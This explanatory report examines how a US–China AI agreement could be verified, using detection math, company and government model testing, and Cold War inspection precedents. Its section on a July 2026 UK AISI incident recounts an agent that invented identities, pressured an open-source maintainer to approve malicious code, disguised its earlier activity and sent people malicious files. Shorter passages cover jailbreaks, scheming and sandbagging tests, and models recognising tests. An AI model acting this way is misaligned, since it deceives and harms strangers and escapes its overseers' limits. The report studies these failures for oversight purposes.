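Much of this protection does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the equipment-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The human layers could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. These layers are also likely to fail together, since a small, loyal and well-guarded team is hard to recruit informants from, hard to catch lying and unlikely to produce a whistleblower. An agreement that took effect now would therefore have fewer than three independent layers against a well-run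 secret project.

Intelligence agencies have missed secret projects before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that they did not reliably detect Iraq's secret nuclear facilities. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI computing abroad, which suggests that the present ones are inadequate.

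### How much detection is enough?

Inspections can prevent a violation without being certain to find it, as long as cheating is a bad bet. Let *g* be what a government gains from a violation that nobody detects, *c* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *p* the probability of being caught, all compared with keeping the agreement. The expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

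*p* > *g* / (*g* + *c*).

In the earlier example of a government tempted to pull ahead alone, *g* was 1 and *c* was 2, which gives the same threshold of one third.

Now suppose that a secret training run would be worth 30 to a government if undetected, and that discovery would leave it 20 worse off through sanctions, lost chip imports and a rival resuming the race. Inspections deter the run only if *p* is above 30/50, or 60 per cent. The 96 per cent rate at declared labs is well above that threshold, but the 58 per cent average is just below it and the 20 per cent rate at undeclared sites is far below it.

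If the government expects the run to give it a decisive and lasting advantage, worth 1,000 instead of 30, *p* must be above 1,000/1,020, or 98 per cent. The chance of detection is below that even at the declared labs. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the target for detecting significant diversions of material under international nuclear safeguards at about 90 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detection deters a violation only if the gain is less than nine times the loss.

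The other way to deter a violation that offers a decisive gain is to raise the penalty. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain, or over 4,000 in this example. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks as possible responses. Most of these also hurt the country that imposes them, so a violator may doubt that its rival would carry them out. It may also expect its new advantage to protect it from punishment. For both reasons, only detection early enough to stop the project should count towards *p*.

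Plan A tries to solve this problem by keeping *g* small. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners expect the two governments to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If they are right, inspectors could miss a small project for several years without it gaining that advantage. But the delay depends on the secret project neither getting better algorithms from the much larger legal industry nor inventing them itself. If an agreement limits computing but lets research continue freely, a hidden site would be able to do more with the same chips every year.

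### False alarms

Auditors can also flag a lab that has done nothing wrong. Suppose they mistakenly flag 1 in 100 of the innocent jobs they investigate. In six months they investigate 300 jobs, so a lab that has kept every rule has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of receiving at least one flag. A lab that runs five forbidden jobs a month is almost certain to receive one. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence of cheating, and a government that thought the chance of cheating was 10 per cent before the flag should still think it is about 10 per cent.

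A second team could re-examine every flag. If it upheld 9 in 10 correct flags and 1 in 20 mistaken ones, the innocent lab's chance of an upheld flag would drop to 14 per cent, while the chance of catching the guilty lab would fall only from 96 to 94 per cent. An upheld flag should raise the other government's estimate of the chance that the lab is guilty from 10 to about 43 per cent. That justifies a closer look, but a government that imposed sanctions at this point would punish an innocent lab more often than a guilty one.

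Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific issue, then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the data centre or a partial penalty. Each step makes a false accusation less likely but gives a real violator more time. A month spent on clarification would use up half the time available to stop the two-month violation above. A temporary pause is probably the best compromise when the suspected job is large, because it stops the work before the dispute is settled. It is also expensive for an innocent lab, so a rival would be tempted to demand it often.

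### Why do the experts disagree?

The AI Frontiers essay says that monitoring for forbidden training runs or research "may be largely trivial with human inspectors." It also says the two governments could confidently count the world's chips. The more cautious studies leave open the possibility that verification could work, but they consider a different kind of violation and inspector.

| | Violation it plans for | What inspectors may see | When it could work |
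|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Unapproved work in known labs, or a large hidden project | Nearly everything, including trade secrets | Now |
| Scher and Thiergart | A well-resourced state, perhaps training one model across many modest sites | As much as physical access allows where technology is missing | Soon for many agreements, given political will, though most methods need years of research |
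| Baker and colleagues | A determined state using thousands of chips for months | Only what confidential checks reveal | Partly now, through staff and intelligence; confidently only after much more research |
| Harack and colleagues | Training spread over small data centres, including military and intelligence work | Only what confidential checks reveal | Within a few years of serious effort, for work in data centres |

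Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about secrecy. Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues look for methods that would let a state prove what its chips did without revealing its models, data or code. That requires hardware that neither side can corrupt, which is not ready. The AI Frontiers proposal avoids the problem because it would let inspectors see the secrets. Despite their caution, Scher and Thiergart agree with the essay that physical inspection can often replace missing technology. Inspections of known labs could begin early if governments accept that much exposure; otherwise, the longer timetables apply.

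The size of the violation matters just as much. AI Frontiers assumes that frontier training is too large to hide, which is reasonable for the biggest runs today. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume instead that developers will be able to train a large model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart consider sites of about 5,000 chips, which are too small for satellites to find reliably, so they would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

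Whole-lab inspection seems likely to catch a company that breaks the rules in its own data centres, particularly if the work takes many months. It seems much less likely to catch a government that set aside tens of thousands of chips before signing. AI Frontiers acknowledges that inspectors must rule out large hidden projects, but it treats satellite images and electricity records as an additional precaution. For a state deciding whether to trust a rival, searching for undeclared chips matters more than inspecting declared labs, and auditors inside those labs can contribute little to the search.

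## What have tests and audits of AI companies shown so far?

No government has let a rival inspect its labs or test its unreleased models, so estimates of what inspectors would catch remain untested. The closest evidence comes from competing companies, friendly governments and private evaluators that have examined frontier models since 2024. In almost all of these cases the developer agreed to the examination, and in the rest it had already published the model's weights.

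### Two competitors test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but customers were already using all of them, so this was not pre-release testing. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's tests of the Claude models had mixed results. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the Claude models kept to the instructions slightly better than o3 did, but they were easier to jailbreak, or talk out of a refusal. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more, so which models did better depends on how one weighs refusals against mistakes.

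Anthropic published its results the same day. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Each company published flaws in its competitor's models and admitted where its own did worse, which is some evidence that competitors can report on each other fairly, at least when no release depends on the result.

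The scores themselves were less reliable. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. Opus 4's results on tests for scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a goal) also depended on the settings, and were worse when the model could reason before answering. For one set of tests, OpenAI reused prompts that people had found while attacking particular models, so the tests could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results. If an agreement delayed a model's release after a bad score, grading mistakes like these could be enough to start a dispute between governments.

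It is hard to trace any change in a model to the exercise. OpenAI launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out, so some findings concerned models it was already replacing. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results supported its existing research priorities, and that standard testing software would make another round of testing easier.

A commercial dispute did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from testing the safety of each other's models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. A tester whose access depends on the developer's goodwill can lose it over a dispute unrelated to safety.

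### The second round that never happened

The two companies nearly agreed on a more formal round of testing in 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, gives the main terms. The contract would have been legally binding and would have excluded unreleased models. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API for vulnerabilities and possible dangers, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

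*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports second-hand that the two companies' talks reached the contract stage before they dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. A company that reveals where its model fails bears the commercial cost immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. It also receives a written warning that a court could later use against it, a risk that companies outside the scheme avoid.

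Both explanations are plausible, but the same obstacles existed in 2025, when the companies went ahead and published the results. Either the stakes had risen by 2026 or something else ended the talks. The proposed terms are more informative than speculation about why the talks failed. Two American companies would not include unreleased models, even with lawyers on both sides and courts that could enforce the contract. A promise not to keep data would provide much less assurance between an American lab and a Chinese one.

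Interest in cooperation has since revived. In September 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). After Musk proposed his version of cross-testing that month, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called it "the smartest safety idea in months," Ehsan reports.

### Tests between friendly governments

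Governments have gone further than the companies by testing models before release. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and its British counterpart published a joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a month later by a joint test of OpenAI's o1. Both developers had given the institutes early access.

Each institute ran its own cyber tests on the Claude model, and the results differed slightly. The American testers gave it 40 hacking challenges, and it solved 13, one fewer than their best comparison model. The British testers used a different set of tasks, and it solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level ones, compared with 29 per cent for their best comparison model.

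These results are compatible, since luck alone can easily move a score on 40 challenges by 7 or 8 percentage points. But if a rule had forbidden the release of any model with better cyber skills than the best existing one, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London based on the raw scores. Rival testers would need to agree on the tasks, the comparison models and a margin for chance before they saw any scores.

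The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a wider group of governments, found the same problem in its first joint exercise, which tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. Small differences in method, and even in how the testers hosted the model, could change the results. Because anyone could download the model, the exercise put no company's secrets at risk and provides little evidence of how the members would handle an unreleased one.

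The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Ten friendly members took most of two years to produce voluntary guidance, so the United States and China are unlikely to agree on binding pass marks in a few months.

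UK AISI has also tested whether unreleased models would sabotage safety research, a more sensitive matter than hacking skill. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed case of such sabotage. The result leaves open what the models might do in other settings. It does show that a foreign government can test an American company's unfinished model for disloyal conduct without a diplomatic row, at least when that government is a close ally.

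### Washington closes the door for 17 days

Even an ally cannot count on access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that it wanted to make US systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A blunter reason, "Because they're American companies," is quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

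*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Anthropic's September refusal to submit a model to UK AISI as its second within a month, so the first came earlier in September or in late August. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no power to compel companies to share models, so it could not object on legal grounds. The same paper says the companies restored UK AISI's access after 17 days. Washington had dropped its request by then, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

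If a scheme allowed 30 days for testing, a 17-day suspension would leave testers with 13. A government could impose such a suspension whenever it expected an awkward finding. A joint scheme would therefore have to extend the testing period by the length of any suspension, so that the developer gained nothing from the delay.

The White House's security reason would apply much more strongly to China. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to whoever receives it first, and Washington wanted time to repair its own systems before even the British had the model. Washington would surely insist on the same head start over Beijing, and Beijing would want one for Chinese models. If the domestic review took 30 days and the foreign test another 30, a developer would wait two months unless the two overlapped.

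### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

The most serious accident in cross-border testing so far happened in Britain, during an exercise UK AISI had considered routine. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. In each run, an AI agent had to solve a security challenge on its own, such as finding a protected piece of data.

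The testers had given the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. Both choices were common practice and were meant to show the most the models could do.

On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

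The agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious programs. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

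UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because the sample is small and the runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

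### Was it the model or the test?

The set-up partly explains the agent's behaviour. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The instructions also did not tell it to leave real people alone, because UK AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed this instruction. But in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

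When UK AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the testers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that the attack would be harmful. A questionnaire about the model's values would therefore have been far more reassuring than its conduct. In its own assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

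Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may only have become better at recognising a test.

The incident is partly good news for supporters of outside testing. A foreign public body discovered serious misconduct in an American model and published its finding, and the developer cooperated instead of disputing the facts. However, Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June, so the finding came after a limited release.

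UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the end of September. By then it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of each test, and changed how it designs tests. A similar two-month pause in a mutual scheme would leave one side without its main source of information, and the other side might refuse to keep doing its part.

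### Who answers for a test that goes wrong?

The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, three days before the alert. For those three days, the agent attacked strangers from British government computers, and nobody in the government knew. UK AISI contacted GitHub, an American company, helped it remove what the agent had left behind and informed the users involved. Trust between Britain and the United States made that easy. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese institute, an explanation three days later would have sounded like an excuse.

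A joint scheme could reduce the danger by keeping test machines off the internet and giving agents local copies of the tools they need. This would make the test less realistic, because the agent could not look for help online as a real attacker would. Where testers need a connection, both governments should be able to watch the traffic live, and either should be able to cut the connection. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

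Isolation does not remove every risk, because testers also make mistakes when they write the scenario. Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers, described one such mistake in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had asked a model to play the accomplice of a malicious employee and break into a company's database. Its engineers had picked a company name they believed was fictional, and the firm later singled out that choice when it explained what went wrong. Checking the names and addresses in a scenario is tedious, but two rival governments would have good reason to do it together.

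Liability is harder to divide. UK AISI opened the internet connection, disabled the filters and wrote the faulty prompt, but Anthropic built the model that deceived a stranger to finish a task. If the scheme made testers pay for all damage, they would restrict the model so heavily that they learned little. If it made developers pay, they could reasonably demand control of the test environment, which would also give them control of the evidence.

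The two governments might instead agree that the testing side pays for damage caused by a failure to follow the containment rules, and that they share the cost of any other damage. They would have to compensate victims before arguing over the shares. States are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts, so an injured software company probably couldn't recover much by suing a foreign testing institute.

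Both sides would also need the same records. After the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis, and UK AISI planned to have METR conduct an independent review. Friendly investigators can exchange logs after the event, but rivals would each need to store an identical copy as the test runs, because neither would trust logs that the other produced after an attack.

### Testing without an invitation

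The US government had tested other Chinese models without Beijing's agreement before it tested Kimi K3. In the autumn of 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When the testers used a common jailbreak, one of the three models, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

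This is useful evidence about the weights, because anyone who downloads them can repeat the test and DeepSeek could not have prepared a special version for it. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own online service, where the company can add filters.

The evaluation also shows that a government can use test results to promote its own country's products when the two sides have no agreement about how to use them. CAISI measured the models' security flaws, their cost, and how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, then presented the findings as a reason to buy American, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." Beijing had no part in choosing the questions and no agreed way to challenge the results. Chinese officials could easily dismiss even the jailbreak figures, the findings most relevant to safety, as advertising.

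A mutual scheme would therefore have to separate the tests from trade promotion, perhaps by forbidding both sides from publishing rankings or using the results in marketing. Otherwise, a developer that expects a hostile government to use tests of its published weights to create bad publicity could have one more reason to keep its next model closed, where that government can't test it.

### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

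Embedded evaluation is much newer than testing. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic is paying Faculty, but said when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way. METR's team followed in October, and its study of research speed-up is the most substantial result so far.

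In the first weeks of talks, the companies and the evaluators argued about publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence." Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors.

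According to Stan, both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic says that its past evaluators decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says that it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes only confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts. Readers can discount a report with large declared cuts, but an approved report from a new evaluator is harder to judge because they cannot tell what the company would have refused to approve.

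Reuters also describes two safeguards under discussion. Lab employees might observe the evaluators at work, and an evaluator at one lab might be barred from working at another at the same time. The first would protect secrets but make it difficult for staff to speak to evaluators in confidence. The second would prevent the most obvious leaks, but evaluators are few, and it would limit how many labs each could serve. The underlying difficulty is that judging a risk sometimes requires information the lab regards as a trade secret. If an American company and an American non-profit struggle to agree on redactions, a Chinese inspector's report on the same lab would be far more contentious.

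METR's three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found weaknesses that no test of a finished model would have revealed. The review, published in October, is the best evidence so far for the value of giving auditors deep access. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training as well. UK AISI, known mainly for its pre-release tests, now sees risks emerging earlier, during development, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

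A broader experiment is due to start within weeks. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that the six signatories of its September accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before anyone has settled what to measure the companies against.

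The accord's auditors would be the first to audit most of the leading American companies under one set of commitments, which would make it easier to compare well-run labs with careless ones. But the companies will hire the auditors, so a foreign government will learn something only if the auditors can publish findings that embarrass their clients.

### What has nobody tried?

| Feature of a regime between rivals | Nearest trial | What is still missing |
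|---|---|---|
| Early access to a rival state's models | UK AISI's tests of American models | A tester whom the developer's government regards as an adversary |
| Matching terms for both sides | The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025 | Unreleased models, and governments instead of companies |
| Consequences for a failed test | None across a border | A foreign tester who can delay a release |
| Access that the host cannot withdraw | Faculty and METR at Anthropic | Inspectors whom neither the lab nor its government can remove at will |
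| A binding way to settle disputes | Separate reviews after the July incident | A referee whom both sides must obey |
| Detection of state-ordered cheating | The sandbagging game with UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI | A real lab and government trying to deceive the inspectors |

In the joint US–UK tests, both institutes tested American models, so the tests do not fill the gap in the second row. Britain gave the United States no comparable access to a British rival's secrets.

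Allies could rehearse some of the features missing from past tests. The American government could ask a lab to disguise a model's abilities and see whether UK AISI noticed. It could also hide a small training run in a data centre and invite British inspectors to look for it. Both exercises would test methods against a determined opponent at little diplomatic risk, and would give far better estimates of detection rates than invented numbers.

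Tests between allies can't easily reproduce the incentives that rivals would face. A British tester gains almost nothing by inventing a fault in an American model, and an American lab has little reason to fear what the British would do with an honest finding. The first reliable evidence on how testers and labs behave when their countries are rivals will have to come from the United States and China, perhaps from a trial on models that both have already released.

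## What do earlier inspections between rival states show?

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. That summer, each also stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. These are the closest precedents for mutual testing and embedded auditing, and the two governments had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other at the time.

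### Two ways to measure a rival's bomb

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments promised to respect the limit, but 14 years later the treaty was still unratified, mainly because they could not agree on how to measure the size of a test. The Soviet Union wanted to rely on seismometers, which can record the tremor from thousands of kilometres away. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the US government thought this method could be wrong by as much as 100 per cent. If that means a factor of two, a reading of 150 kilotons could have come from a test between 75 and 300 kilotons. Each side had already challenged the other over violations that had not happened.

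The US government preferred a method called CORRTEX, which it considered more accurate. Technicians lower a cable into a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave destroys the cable from the bomb upwards, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield, or explosive power. This required foreign technicians to work beside a nuclear weapon at a secret site. Soviet officials would consider CORRTEX only if it measured the yield without revealing anything about the bomb's design.

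In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country, and called this the Joint Verification Experiment. The White House already preferred CORRTEX, and in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept the method's routine use.

The rules filled 105 pages. Forty-five Soviet staff worked in Nevada, in a fenced trailer camp that Americans could enter only by invitation. Each side could search the other's belongings without restriction. In July, Soviet inspectors searched crates that three Americans had packed at the Soviet site and found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples. US officials called it a misunderstanding and did not send the three back, and the experiment went ahead.

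Before either explosion, each side gave the other the yields of five past tests, along with geological data and rock cores. The strength of a tremor depends on the rock as well as the bomb, so each side could use this information to correct its seismic estimates of the other's tests. By one estimate from the period, seismic readings would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 once scientists had calibrated them for the Soviet site. A reading of 150 kilotons would mean a test of between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

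The first bomb exploded some 600 metres under Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The two governments eventually agreed on a protocol that provided for both seismic and cable measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and for on-site inspections above 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the cooperation with making ratification possible in 1990. By the time the treaty took effect that December, the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test. The United States stopped testing in 1992, so inspectors had little chance to use their new rights.

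The United States and China could copy much of this procedure. Each would choose one model, and both teams would run their preferred tests on both models. They could begin by exchanging old test results for already public models, as the physicists exchanged past yields. This would show whether the two sides get the same score for the same model before any release depends on the scores.

But a bomb's yield does not fall because someone is measuring it, whereas a model's score depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities. The visiting physicists took home a few measurements, while AI testers would take home thousands of answers that could help train a rival model. The 150-kiloton limit was still useful 16 years after the two sides chose it, but a capability limit for AI would be out of date much sooner. Each host had also announced its explosion, so the experiment provided no evidence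 about finding secret tests.

### Thirty inspectors outside a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), American teams of ten could visit 130 Soviet sites in the first 60 days of inspections, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. Initial teams from both sides checked the declared numbers, and later teams watched the hosts destroy the missiles. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

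Another group of inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The American inspectors therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed railcar.

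In return, the Soviet Union could monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, where the company Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors on duty around the clock for up to 13 years.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the plant | No access | No access |
| Perimeter patrols | 4.7 kilometres | About 3.2 kilometres |
| What inspectors could stop | Any vehicle or railcar big enough to hold a banned missile | Any vehicle big enough to hold a Pershing II first stage |
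| What they could measure | Weight, outside dimensions, and an X-ray image of the missile in its canister | Weight, length and diameter |
| What they could have opened | Eight missile canisters a year | No matching right, because the plant did not ship similar missiles |

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, was essential to the American plan, but it was not ready until January 1990, 18 months after the inspectors arrived. Until then they relied on outside measurements and the eight canisters they could open each year. If Votkinsk had shipped 80 canisters in a year and hidden SS-20s in eight of them, opening eight at random would have had a 59 per cent chance of exposing at least one. With only one hidden missile, the chance would have been 10 per cent.

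CargoScan then caused the most serious dispute at either plant. In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to the storage of the scans, the operating procedures and the safety rules for the X-rays. On March 1 a missile left the plant, and the Soviets refused to move its railcar into the scanner. The two sides agreed to keep the missile in a building in the American compound, where inspectors could watch it while their governments discussed the problem.

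On March 9 the plant removed the railcar anyway. The inspectors took photographs and had the canister opened, as the treaty allowed, but two more railcars left unscanned that day. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk. By the end of March the scanner was working under modified procedures. Lifflander (2015) calls the crisis a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

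The two governments had begun much of the work of settling disputes before the crisis. The Special Verification Commission, a joint body, had been meeting in Geneva since June 1988. In December 1989 the governments signed a memorandum that set detailed procedures for the inspectors' equipment, patrols and measurements. The inspectors also had another way to check a missile if the scanner was unavailable. An AI agreement would need similar fallbacks, such as a right to copy the logs of a disputed training run and to pause the run until experts arrive.

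How each side treated the other's inspectors depended heavily on how its own were treated. The American commanders at Votkinsk often visited Magna, Utah, to see how the Soviet inspectors were living. The Soviet team there had new apartments with a swimming pool and gave talks to local clubs. The Americans at Votkinsk lived in a compound of about one hectare and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, which their hosts often refused. Both sides signed two originals of every inspection report and each kept one, so neither could later alter the record.

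The INF inspections ended in 2001, when their 13-year term expired. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range missiles. In October 2009 the two governments signed an agreement, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), on ending the monitoring there. START expired that December, and its successor, New START, did not provide for resident inspectors.

The INF Treaty's ban on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, so it stayed in force after the inspections ended. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 until it withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen the disputed weapon even if they had stayed, because it was a cruise missile developed elsewhere. An AI agreement whose inspection rights expired before its rules could face the same problem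 much sooner.

Votkinsk is strong evidence that rivals can host each other's inspectors for years, but it supports embedded auditing less than the comparison suggests. The inspectors never entered the plant. They could work from the gate because a missile is large and has to leave by road or rail. A lab can send a copy of a model's weights over a network and keep the original. Gate inspections would be more useful for counting chips entering a data centre.

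Magna shows that a private company can host inspectors from a rival state. But Hercules was a military contractor with good reason to cooperate with its government, and it had already stopped making the banned motors. A frontier lab would have to expose its most valuable current work to people from a country where its competitors are based.

### How many visits are enough?

Governments have long disagreed about how many inspections to allow. In 1963 the United States wanted seven a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection. War on the Rocks argues that anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode.

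New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were for sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts exposed its front section, with the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them.

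A small quota can still be effective when a violation lasts for years. If 5 per cent of a country's missiles carried extra warheads, ten inspections a year, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have a 40 per cent chance of finding a violation in the first year (1 − 0.95¹⁰). After three years the chance would be 79 per cent. The host would also have to keep every base ready for a visit, because it would not know which the inspectors would choose next.

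A missile inspector could do without records of what happened between visits because an extra warhead would still be there at the next one. An AI violation might be over much sooner. Eighteen evenly spaced visits a year would leave about 20 days between them, enough time to start and finish a two-week training run. Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips had done since the last visit, and some way to know that the host had not altered those records.

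The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. Ritter (2022), a member of the first American team at Votkinsk, recounted Russia's argument that the United States was seeking an unfair advantage by demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russia access to American ones. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States then withheld some of its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

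The United States and Russia both said they would respect New START's warhead limit until the treaty expired in February 2026. But without inspections, neither could check the other's compliance, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show how many warheads each missile carries. The inspections ended because of a pandemic, a war and a dispute about travel, none of which had much to do with compliance. A crisis over Taiwan or trade could end inspections under a US–China AI agreement in the same way, and satellites would be a weaker fallback because they show even less about software than about missiles.

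### A right that no state has used

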